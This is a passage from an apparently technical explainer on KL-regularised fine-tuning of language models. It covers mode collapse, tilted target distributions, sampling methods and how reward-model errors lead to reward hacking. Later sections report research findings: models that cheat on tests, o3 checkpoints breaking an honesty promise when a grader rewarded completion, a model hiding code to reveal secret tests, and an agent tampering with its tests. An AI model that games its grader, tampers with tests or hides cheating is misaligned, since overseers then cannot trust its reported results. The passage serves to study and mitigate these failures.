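Reverse KL favours the policy that almost ignores one side, because it heavily penalises producing outcomes that are rare in the target. Forward KL favours the even spread, although that policy hits the obstacle a third of the time, because it heavily penalises missing outcomes that are common in the target. Researchers therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

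The usual labels for KL divergences, such as "mass-covering" for forward KL, can mislead. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows this with a model that has an old skill and is learning a new one. Ordinary supervised training on examples of the new skill minimises a forward KL. If the two skills never produce the same outputs, and the model gives the old one a probability of w, the loss contains the term −log(1 − w). This term is lowest at w = 0, so the training erases the old skill. Reverse KL keeps the old skill at 30% if the target distribution gives it 30%. Forward KL would do the same if 30% of the training examples showed the old skill.

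Replacing the usual penalty with β KL(π0‖π) doesn't amount to forward-KL training either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it changes the ideal distribution to

π(x) = β π0(x)/(Λ − r(x))

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. When A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and starting probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, this gives 0.445, 0.088 and 0.467 at β = 1. The usual penalty gives 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06. Equally rewarded outputs still keep their original odds.

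Developers sometimes apply the wrong penalty by accident. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined two common ways of estimating the penalty from a model's own outputs. Both are correct on average, but training depends on the slope. The simpler estimate, log(π(x)/π0(x)), works correctly when developers subtract it from the reward. If they add it directly to the loss instead, its average slope is zero because probabilities always sum to one, so the penalty contributes only noise.

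The other estimate is π0(x)/π(x) − 1 − log(π0(x)/π(x)). When it is added to the loss and the output is a single token, it has the slope of the forward KL. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method that generates several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, adds this estimate to its loss. When Shah and colleagues trained two language models on maths problems, the correct version was stable and gave better results. Adding the simpler estimate to the loss made some runs unstable, and subtracting the other estimate from the reward made training break down.

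### A target the model can't reach

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses the case where the reward is pass-or-fail and the model can't represent the ideal result. Dymetman calls π0 restricted to passing outputs the filtered model, which is the limit of the tilted distribution as β approaches zero. The filtered model can't be used directly as a target for reverse KL, because the divergence is infinite if a model gives any probability to a failing output, and ordinary language models give every string some probability. *MaD-RL* (2026) avoids the same difficulty in its reverse-KL experiments by giving every outcome a small minimum probability in the target.

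The usual approach is to lower β, but this favors a higher pass rate even when the outputs become much less varied. One policy scores higher than another in training if its pass rate is higher by more than β times its extra divergence from π0. In Dymetman's example with five possible outputs, one policy passes 93% of the time and otherwise stays close to the filtered model. Another passes 98% of the time but gives the same output 88% of the time. Their divergences from π0 are 0.44 and 1.22, so the second policy scores higher once β is below 0.064.

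The filtered model would beat both policies, but Dymetman cites proofs that, for some base models and simple checks, no model that generates one token at a time can match it. Repeating a single correct answer is much easier, because the model only has to memorise one token at each step.

In a small experiment, the outputs are strings of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a string passes if its first and last digits match. The base model passes about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses the last digit based only on the middle one, so it has no access to the first digit, which the last must match. At β = 0.2, 97% of its outputs are 000, 111 or 222, and at β = 0.1, 97% are 000. The other six passing strings have about 49% of the probability in the filtered model but almost disappear from the trained model's outputs.

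Forward KL doesn't solve this, because the restricted model that minimises it keeps much more variety but passes only 39% of the time. Limited capacity doesn't fully explain the collapse, because training from the base model still collapsed at low β after Dymetman removed the restriction so that the model could represent the filtered distribution. Dymetman describes the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

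Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use a family of divergences between forward and reverse KL, controlled by a number α. If p is the filtered model, each output earns

(p(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1

up to a fixed maximum, so a failing output earns −1. At α = 0.5, a correct proof that the model writes a quarter as often as it should earns 1, while one that it writes four times too often earns −0.5. At α = 0.99, the same proofs earn 0.014 and −0.014, so training rewards correctness and almost ignores variety.

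Kruszewski and colleagues trained a model to write proofs that the Lean proof checker could verify. Training with low values of α produced models that solved more problems at least once in 256 attempts than any other method they tested, while high values gave the best success rate for a single attempt. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety mainly to reverse KL, as does *Beyond Mode Collapse*, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it mainly to the target. The direction of the divergence matters when a model falls short of its target, while the choice of target matters even when the model matches it exactly.

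### Training in proportion to reward

Some methods drop the exponential and aim to produce each outcome with a probability proportional to its reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) motivates this by analysing training without a penalty. Such training reinforces common successes more often than rare ones, so their probabilities grow faster. Suppose two successful outcomes start with probabilities of 20% and 10%, and a failing outcome has the other 70%. The paper's equation implies that the odds between the two successes rise from 2:1 to about 14:1 by the time the failure rate falls to 1%.

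Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they say that such collapse is inevitable regardless of the optimisation method or penalty. The ideal steps described by Huang and colleagues multiply the probabilities of both successes by the same factor, and the target under a fixed KL penalty also keeps the odds at 2 to 1.

One proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. Common outcomes then lose their advantage, and the stable result is p(x) = r(x)/Σ r. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Doubling every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, but adding 100 to each makes the three outcomes almost equally likely. With exponential weighting, doubling the rewards would change the probabilities and adding a constant would not. Many mediocre outcomes can also receive more total probability than an excellent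 one, as they did for the maximum-entropy agent with 1,001 actions.

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) have the same aim. They treat probability as a fluid flowing through partial outputs. Training adjusts the flows so that the amount entering each partial output equals the amount leaving it, and the amount reaching each finished output equals its reward. FlowRL adapts this idea to language models.

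Sinha and colleagues used HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has a known set of valid answers, to compare FlowRL, ordinary GRPO and GRPO with inverse probability scaling. The table gives the share of the valid answers each model found.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

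The 43.9% is the best result from fifteen combinations of settings. The other fourteen ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%, all better than ordinary GRPO. In a drug-design test, the scaled method found 1,478 high-scoring molecules, while REINVENT found one. But REINVENT found 5,433 in GX-Chen and colleagues' version of the test, so the set-ups evidently differ and the size of the gain is hard to interpret.

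The method also estimates an outcome's probability by counting how often it repeats within a group of answers, so it has to recognise when two answers are the same outcome. In a group of sixteen essays, no two will be identical, so every reward is divided by the same number and the correction has no effect. For the correction to work on essays, someone would have to decide which ones count as alike.

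### Sampling without retraining

Developers can instead leave the model unchanged and select among its outputs. Best-of-N sampling generates N outputs and returns the one with the highest reward. If the model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, best-of-ten sampling returns them with probabilities 0.349, 0.556 and 0.096. No tilted distribution matches this exactly, because the odds between A and B require β = 0.36, while those between A and C require β = 0.62.

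Best-of-N uses only the reward's ranking of the outputs. It can make an output at most N times as probable as it was under π0, which limits how far the distribution moves. But a larger N gives more chances to find an output that the reward model overrates. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, point out that best-of-N uses the reward only after generation has finished, so it may need a very large N to find a rare good output.

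Sequential Monte Carlo uses the reward earlier. It develops many partial outputs, called particles, at the same time. At intervals it estimates how promising each one is, copies the best and drops the worst. To sample from the tilted distribution, it needs the soft value of each partial output:

V(partial output) = β log E[exp(r(finished output)/β)]

The average covers all the ways the original model might finish. Suppose a half-made image is equally likely to get a reward of 0 or 4. At β = 1 its soft value is 3.3, which is higher than that of an image certain to score 3. The same optimistic average misled Levine's agent about the coin toss, but it is correct here because the sampler can discard unlucky results.

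In diffusion image generators, the slope of the soft value also gives the adjustment for each denoising step. If the soft value were exact, following this slope would produce the tilted distribution. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes two common approximations. One predicts the average finished image and scores it, but early in denoising this average can be very different from any of the possible images. The other finishes the image many times, scores each version and averages the results, which takes a lot of computation.

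The paper's own method joins the early layers of an image generator to the later layers of a reward model, so the combined network can score noisy images directly. Training one such network took about 10 hours on a single processor, and using it made one guidance method 3.7 times as fast. But the network learns the ordinary average reward, because this made training more stable. In the example above, it would value the uncertain image at 2 and rank that image below the one certain to score 3.

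Repeated copying in sequential Monte Carlo can also leave most particles descended from the same ancestor, which reduces variety. Kim and colleagues avoid copying by steering all the particles towards the one that currently looks best. Their method came first in 29 of 36 comparisons with sequential Monte Carlo and ordinary best-of-N. They prove that its guidance corresponds to the limit as β approaches zero, so these results aren't evidence that it reproduces a tilted distribution at any ordinary temperature.

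### Which targets can be sampled efficiently

For some rewards, an efficient sampler probably doesn't exist. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) studies which tilted distributions a diffusion model can sample from, assuming its denoising directions are exact.

There is an efficient sampling algorithm for convex rewards, which curve upwards and so favour extremes, as long as the reward depends on only a few directions in the space of outputs. The algorithm approximates the reward from above using a set of linear functions. Tilting a distribution by a linear function is easy, so the algorithm picks one of these tilts at random with suitable probabilities, draws a sample from the tilted distribution, and accepts or rejects it to correct for the approximation. The running time grows exponentially with the number of directions that affect the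 reward, but only polynomially with the size of the output.

Sampling can be much harder when the reward is concave, with its peak in the middle. Moitra and colleagues cite a proof that it can be intractable even when the reward depends on a single direction, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. For example, suppose a model produces random lists of +1s and −1s, and the reward is minus the square of a weighted sum of the entries. At a low enough β, almost every sample from the target would be a list whose weighted sum is zero, if one exists. Finding such a list is a classic hard problem, so sampling from this target is hard even though the target is easy to write down.

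Concave rewards become manageable if the penalty measures how far outputs move instead of how much their probabilities change. The algorithm draws an output from the original model and moves it to the point that best balances reward against distance. The resulting target distribution differs from the one a KL penalty gives. In one example, the original outputs cluster equally around −2 and 2, and the reward is highest at 2. A KL penalty keeps both clusters but reduces the one at −2 to about 11% of outputs. The distance penalty moves that cluster to 0, so half the outputs fall where the original model rarely produced any.

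Guidance can also miss the intended distribution. In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026) train an image generator on pictures labelled with seven reward scores so that users can request high scores. They interpret their guidance formula as sampling from a tilted distribution, but Moitra and colleagues cite an analysis of simple mixtures in which guidance does not sample from the intended one.

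### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose a fine-tuned chatbot gives nearly the same answer to every request for a story. A developer can use the log-odds formula to check whether the target distribution is also this narrow. For any pair of stories, the developer calculates the target's log-odds from the rewards and the probabilities under π0, then compares them with the trained model's log-odds. If the model matches the target, r(x) − β log(π(x)/π0(x)) has the same value for every story. The test must include stories drawn from the original model, because otherwise a chatbot that always writes the same story would pass.

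If the log-odds agree, the problem is in the target. If they disagree, the chatbot's behaviour is weak evidence of whether the target is good, and the developer can judge the target separately with the accept-or-reject search described earlier.

A pass-or-fail reward allows a simpler check. The target distribution multiplies the original odds of passing by exp(1/β), so a model that passes 10% of the time before training should pass about 90% of the time after it at β = 0.23. If the model instead passes 99% of the time and has lost most of its variety, it has overshot the target.

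To find out why training missed the intended distribution, the developer can fit a copy of the model to accepted samples by ordinary supervised learning. If the copy can't match the samples either, the model is probably too limited. If it can, the developer can continue the original training from the copy. If the copy then stays close to the target, that suggests the first run got stuck before reaching it. If the copy drifts away, the likely cause is sampling noise or an error in the penalty code.

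Some failures come from both imperfect training and the wrong target. In the test with 1s and 2s, better training would only have restored the original model's preference for 1. Making the two numbers equally common required a different target.

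## How errors in the reward become reward hacking

A model that matches its target distribution exactly can still behave badly, because the target includes every mistake in the reward. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, the exponential turns that sum into a product:

π*(x) ∝ π0(x) × exp(true(x)/β) × exp(error(x)/β)

If the reward model overrates one output by 2.3β relative to the rest, that output becomes ten times as probable as it should be, compared with the others. An error of 23β makes it about ten billion times as probable.

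### How a rare hack takes over

Suppose a model produces three kinds of output. Most are ordinary, a few are good, and one in 10,000 is a hack, which does harm but gets a very high score from the reward model.

| Output | Probability under π0 | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 1% | 2 | 2 |
| Hack | 0.01% | −5 | 12 |

The tilted distribution depends on β as follows.

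| β | Good outputs | Hacks | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, unchanged | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.06 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 3.8% | 0.51 | −0.14 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 94% | 11.3 | −4.7 |

With a correct reward, the hack would appear about once in 1.6 million outputs at β = 1.

The odds of a hack against an ordinary output are roughly 0.0001 × exp(12/β). They reach one when 12/β equals log 10,000, or 9.2, which happens at β = 1.3. A hack becomes more likely than ordinary outputs roughly when its lead in proxy reward, divided by β, exceeds the log of one over its original probability. Logarithms grow slowly, so being rare gives limited protection. A hack that is ten times rarer needs an extra lead of only 2.3β. At β = 0.1, a lead of 12 is enough to make a hack as likely as an ordinary output, even if the original model would produce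 it only once in 10^52 attempts.

This rule describes the target, but a real training run learns from its own samples and can't reinforce a hack it never samples, so the problem may appear only when a developer trains for longer or draws more samples. Training in rounds can also remove the protection. If a developer trains at β = 2 and then uses the result as the reference distribution for a second round at the same β, the two tilts multiply to give the target for β = 1. Hacks make up 3.8% of outputs after the first round and 94% after the second, although the penalty looks equally strict in both.

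### When more optimisation stops helping

In the table, the average true reward rises slightly before it collapses. As 1/β increases, this average changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward among the target's outputs at that β. The covariance is positive under π0, where outputs with a higher proxy reward also tend to have a higher true reward. It reaches zero at β = 5.3, where the average true reward peaks at 0.024, and is negative at lower β. A developer who tested the reward model only on the original model's outputs would find it informative and get no warning of the collapse.

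*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with a much smaller error. Three outputs have probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and people would find them acceptable 90%, 60% and 40% of the time. The reward model gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the third output. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output has the highest reward. As β approaches zero, average acceptability falls from 74.3% to 40%.

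Average acceptability falls only once β is small, because the worst output's reward is just 0.02 higher than the best one's. According to the formula, as β decreases, average acceptability first rises to 0.86 at about β = 0.035, and it drops below its starting value only when β is below 0.008. The common setting of β = 0.001 would be far below that threshold for rewards on this scale.

Unlike the tilted distribution, best-of-N sampling ignores how far a hack outscores other outputs. In the example with ordinary, good and hacked outputs, it returns a hack whenever one is among the N samples. The average true reward peaks at about 1.7 when N is about 335, compared with a peak of 0.024 for the tilted distribution, and becomes negative when N exceeds about 3,400. Best-of-N reaches a higher peak because ranking alone selects good outputs over ordinary ones, whereas the tilted distribution needs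 a low β to do so, and a low β favours the hack even more.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the peak the hacking threshold. Its results include cases where no hacking occurs, although it has a theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". True reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It rises and then falls only if it increases with the proxy among the lowest-scoring outputs and decreases with it among the highest-scoring ones.

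The theorem's further claim that average true reward can change direction at most once, however the two rewards are related, is too strong. It holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, which is probably the usual case. But suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 80th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-N, the average true reward then rises to 0.27 at N = 6, falls below 0.01 by N = 60 and climbs to 0.63 at N = 10,000.

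*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for how much true reward a developer loses by using the proxy instead of the true reward at the same β. The paper describes this loss as growing exponentially with the error and with 1/β. The formula does contain exp(error/β), but normalisation limits the effect. In the example, the loss can't exceed 7, the gap between the best and worst true rewards.

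Their formulas also let a developer predict the results of ideal training without training the model. The developer samples from the original model, scores the samples with both rewards, and reweights them by exp(proxy/β). In their experiments, which used one reward for both purposes, the estimates typically settled after fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. That would be far too few for rare hacks. In the example, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 samples contain no hack, in which case the developer would predict steady improvement.

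### Errors with heavy tails

The hack in the example has a fixed score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Returns in financial markets are an example.

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under π0, a policy can get an average proxy reward as high as we like with a KL divergence from π0 as small as we like. We can construct such a policy by choosing a high level t and raising the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, while keeping everything else in proportion. Each of those outputs scores more than t, so the average proxy reward rises by about c or more. The divergence is roughly c/t times the log of the factor by which their probability increased. With c = 10,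 the divergence is as follows:

| Original chance of a score above t | Divergence at t = 1,000 | Divergence at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| exp(−t) (light-tailed) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

At t = 1,000,000, the policy produces one of these extreme outputs once in 100,000 attempts, so the average true reward hardly changes unless the true reward also has extreme values. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

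If the reward has heavy tails, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every temperature, so Z is infinite and the tilted target distribution does not exist. The objective J has no maximum either. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible outputs, so in practice Z is finite, but a few outputs with extreme rewards can account for nearly all of it.

The result is much better if the error is independent of the true reward and Z is finite. The factor exp(error/β) then cancels out of the distribution of true reward under π*, so the average true reward is the same as with a perfect reward model at the same β. If true reward has no upper limit, this average grows without limit as β falls. Kwa and colleagues state this for light-tailed errors in general, but it holds at arbitrarily low β only if the tails are thinner than any exponential. With the exp(−t) tail in the table, for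 example, Z is infinite whenever β is 1 or less.

Independence is a strong assumption. In the three-output example, the largest error belongs to the output with the lowest true reward. Kwa and colleagues show that even a proxy that is right on average at every level of true reward can fail. In their example, true reward follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for outputs with a true reward above 1 or below −1, but has large random errors for those in between. If a developer accepts only outputs with ever higher proxy scores, almost all of them come from the middle group. Their average true reward approaches 1 and can't go higher. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but its assumptions imply 1.)

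Kwa and colleagues confirmed the general pattern with simulated rewards, using best-of-N with N up to 65,536. When the errors followed a bell curve, true reward rose steadily as N increased. With most of the heavy-tailed errors they tried, true reward peaked when N was in the hundreds or thousands and then declined. With the heaviest tail, it never rose much above zero.

They also fine-tuned a small language model on a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training method adjusted β to keep the KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later its text was mostly "the", and the proxy reward exceeded one billion. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would have prevented this.

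### Tests of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two ordinary reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy tails. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed in every test except Starling on random tokens, where one outlier made the result ambiguous. The result on Llama text matters more, because a real reference distribution is much more like that text than like random tokens.

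Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one had a reward of 2.24 and a log probability of −1,339.7 under the chat model. They considered a policy that outputs this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves normally. Its KL divergence is about

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35

The paper prints a minus sign before 1,339.7, which would make the result negative, but its answer of 13.35 is correct. It gives the gain in average reward as 0.0257, but the subtraction it prints, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.0190. The gain of 0.0257 is right if the chat model's average reward was −0.3329.

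Either gain is tiny for such a large divergence. Selecting only the best 1.6 outputs in a million would produce the same divergence of 13.35 nats. If rewards follow a bell curve, those outputs score more than 4.6 standard deviations above average. The takeover rule leads to the same conclusion, because a sequence this rare, with a lead of 2.57, overtakes typical outputs only when β is below 0.002.

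These results are reassuring about catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but less so about reward hacking in general. The search covered a minute share of possible sequences. A light-tailed reward also doesn't guarantee a light-tailed error, although Kwa and colleagues consider it strong evidence of one. Most importantly, reward hacking can happen without a heavy tail. The highest possible score in the three-output example is 12, so its tail is as light as possible. A sample of 16,000 outputs would contain at least one of that example's hacks 80% of the time, but a one-in-a-million hack less than 2% of the time.

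Kwa and colleagues point out that earlier experiments found true reward falling as optimisation increased, even though the reward models in their own tests seemed light-tailed. They think this is probably because errors depend on true reward, so that outputs with large errors also tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Limiting the damage

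The simplest remedy is to cap the reward. In the three-output example, capping the proxy at 2 reduces hacks from 94% of outputs to 0.07% at β = 1. This works because no output in that example deserves more than 2. A cap is unsuitable where the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in share trading, because an agent with capped rewards has no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a moderate one.

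Another remedy is to average several reward models. Suppose one model in five gives the hack a reward of 12 and the others correctly give it −5. The average is −1.6, and the hack becomes rarer than it was under π0. But if all five make the same mistake, the average is still 12. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of models n grows, the results approach those of the average reward model at a rate of 1/√n, but any bias the models share remains. They note that models in an ensemble often start from the same pretrained model and so tend to share mistakes.

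The guarantee is also weak at low temperatures, because the constant that multiplies 1/√n can be as large as exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 12 and β = 1, that is about 26 billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't test ensembles experimentally.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calculate how much shared errors limit the benefit of combining models. Suppose each model picks the better of two answers 84% of the time, and the errors follow a bell curve. Four models with independent errors are right 97.7% of the time together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are right 89.7% of the time, and adding more models can't raise this above 92.1%, the accuracy of two independent models. In general, as more models with error correlation η are added, their combined accuracy approaches that of 1/η independent models. A developer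 can also use disagreement between the models as a measure of uncertainty and penalise outputs on which they disagree.

Wang and colleagues' own method combines models by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to a power:

p(x) ∝ π0(x)^α exp(r(x)/β)

An α above 1 "tempers" the original model by favouring its most probable outputs. The method fits the powers to a small set of examples with known true rewards. It gives a useless proxy zero weight and a reliably wrong one a negative weight.

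Wang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science questions with pictures. The original model answered 63.4% correctly when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most probable answer. They paired it with artificial reward models of varying accuracy and used 200 questions to choose the weights. Following the reward model alone gives that model's accuracy, however low. When they allowed only positive weights, accuracy never fell much below that of the original model. When they also allowed negative weights, reward models that were right less than about 40% of the time became useful again, because they showed which answers to avoid.

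A second test combined four language models to choose among sampled solutions to school maths problems. When the weakest model wrote the solutions, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 62.8%. Most of this improvement didn't depend on the calibrated weights, since the best version of ordinary best-of-N reached 59.4%. When the strongest model wrote them, best-of-N was slightly ahead, at 84.5% to 84.3%.

Tempering can also make a hack more common, because it works on individual strings. Suppose the hack is always the same string, while ordinary outputs are spread evenly over a million strings, each a hundred times less likely than the hack. Squaring the probabilities then makes the hack a hundred times more common relative to ordinary outputs as a group.

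Khalaf and colleagues similarly use true rewards to choose how strongly to optimise. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the point where the average true reward stops rising. In one test, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and altered the rewards so that proxy and true reward disagreed only in the top 5%. Choosing the temperature well gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N when N was 50 or more. In other tests, some reward models were misleading from the start, and the best choice was to use the original model unchanged.

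Both methods need true rewards for a sample of outputs, which are easy to get for maths problems and hard to get for advice on long-term policy. The sample must also include the hacks. A sample of a few hundred outputs for each of 200 prompts would probably contain some hacks that occur once in 10,000 outputs, but it would usually miss a hack that occurs once in a million.

Gans recommends leaving the model unchanged where possible and applying preferences by selecting among its outputs. A developer can then replace a faulty scorer without retraining the model. But selecting with a faulty scorer finds the same hacks as training on it. In Gans's example, choosing the highest-scoring of 50 samples returns the worst output 64% of the time.

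A different penalty can make large errors less harmful. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ π(x)²/π0(x) − 1

It grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy makes rare outputs common. If a penalty of strength c multiplies it, the best policy is

π(x) = π0(x) × (1 + (r(x) − average r)/(2c))

as long as this gives no output a negative probability. Probability now increases in a straight line with reward instead of exponentially. At c = 1 in the three-output example, good outputs become twice as common and the hack seven times as common. With a KL penalty, the temperature that doubles the weight of good outputs multiplies the hack's weight by 64. The average true reward is 0.036 with the chi-squared penalty and 0.008 with the KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty also blocks the construction behind catastrophic Goodhart whenever the proxy reward has a finite variance under π0.

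For agents that act over many steps, the choice of distributions the penalty compares also matters. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan show that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective, because a few ordinary-looking actions can lead to a very unusual state. They propose comparing how often the two policies visit each state, using a chi-squared penalty. Kwa and colleagues say their result also applies to a KL penalty on visited states, so changing what the penalty compares is not enough when errors are heavy-tailed.

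If the coding agent that tampers with its tests in one run out of 1,000 is changed to tamper every time, the KL divergence between the outcomes of its runs before and after the change is 6.9, but the chi-squared divergence is 999. The penalty would be the same if the agent were changed to always produce an honest solution that it originally found once in 1,000 runs, because the penalty depends on how rare the outcome was, not on whether it is harmful or valuable.

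### Same outputs, different strategies

A target distribution specifies which outputs a model should produce, but not the strategy the model learns for producing them. Suppose one model tries to do what its developers intend, and another tries to do whatever is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores outputs during training. On tasks where the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the reward has no error and both models can match the target exactly. The models behave differently only on tasks where the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend.

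Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this difference by changing what models believe about their graders. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described the grader as wanting one thing and the users or developers as wanting the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the model seeks reward, each copy should follow the preference that its documents attribute to the grader.

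They put the information into training because a model that reads it in a prompt may disbelieve it or recognise a test. They described both sides' preferences because, in early trials, models that learned only what one party wanted tended to assume the others wanted it too. To check the method, they trained three versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

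They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking its promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

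The supposed preferences changed the odds of breaking the promise by a factor of about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. A similar trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more often, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little. The trend varied in strength across evaluations, and the results don't show how the released o3, which had safety training, would behave.

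Training on hacks had a larger effect. Højmark and colleagues also measured versions of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Training them to cheat seems to have made them more responsive to the grader's perceived preferences in general.

A hack's rarity protects less against a learned strategy of this kind. The takeover rule treats each hack as a separate output with its own probability under the original model. But a model that has learned to work out what its grader checks can find a hack on a new task, even if the original model would almost never have produced that hack.

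More recent models show signs of such behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests, and METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. They also cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

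Developers usually respond to a hack by correcting the reward and training again. This improves the target, and the hack may disappear. But Højmark and colleagues warn that such training might only update a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model could learn that this hack no longer earns reward and keep looking for others.

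## What the distribution says about uncertainty, and what it leaves out

A system is more likely to exploit an error in its reward when it has no information about which parts of the reward rest on good evidence. A target distribution doesn't supply this information, because two outputs can have the same probability for very different reasons.

Suppose an agent must choose between action A, which it considers equally likely to be worth +4 or −4, and action B, which is worth 0. A's average reward is also 0, so exponentiating the average rewards gives each action a probability of one half at every temperature β. The agent would behave the same way if it knew that both actions were worth 0.

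The difference matters if the agent can ask someone about A before acting. It would then take A when A is worth 4 and B otherwise, for an average reward of 2. If the agent already knows that both actions are worth 0, asking gains nothing. The policy is fifty-fifty in both cases, so it can't show when the agent should ask.

### Ways to act on an uncertain reward

An agent can use its beliefs about A in several ways, with very different results at β = 1.

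| Method | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Exponentiate the average reward | 50% |
| Work out the policy for each possible reward, then average the policies | 50% |
| Average the weights exp(r), then normalise | 96.5% |
| Subtract one standard deviation from the average reward, then exponentiate | 1.8% |

The top two methods give the same result here only because A's possible values are symmetrical. If A were worth either +4 or −2, they would give 73% and 55%. Averaging the weights is optimistic in the same way as exact inference, because exp(4) is so much larger than exp(−4) that the bad case barely affects the average.

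Whether to subtract a penalty for spread depends on what the reward means. If +4 and −4 already measure everything the designer cares about, the average includes the possible loss, and a cautious agent gives up good opportunities without gaining anything. The case for caution is stronger when the rewards are estimates and the agent picks the highest one. Suppose 1,000 answers are all worth 0, and the errors in their estimated rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 3.2. If half the estimates had errors a tenth as large, the highest would almost always come from the less reliable half.

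Raising the temperature is a poor way to express doubt because it affects every action, including those whose values are certain. Suppose the agent can also take action C, which is certainly worth −3. Raising β from 1 to 4 leaves A and B equally likely but raises the probability of C from 2.4% to 19%.

A random policy can reflect uncertainty if a designer builds the uncertainty into the reward, as in the earlier example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars. In most applications, the reward includes no such uncertainty.

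### Four quantities that look alike

Researchers describe several different things as uncertainty in a reward or a policy.

| Quantity | What it measures | Do more comparisons reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in choices | How inconsistently a person chooses between the same two options | No |
| Entropy of the policy | How varied the agent's actions are | Not in general, since it depends on β |
| Spread of scores for one output | How much the score varies between people, occasions or models | Only the part that comes from a lack of data |
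| Posterior over reward functions | How plausible each possible reward function is, given the evidence | Usually |

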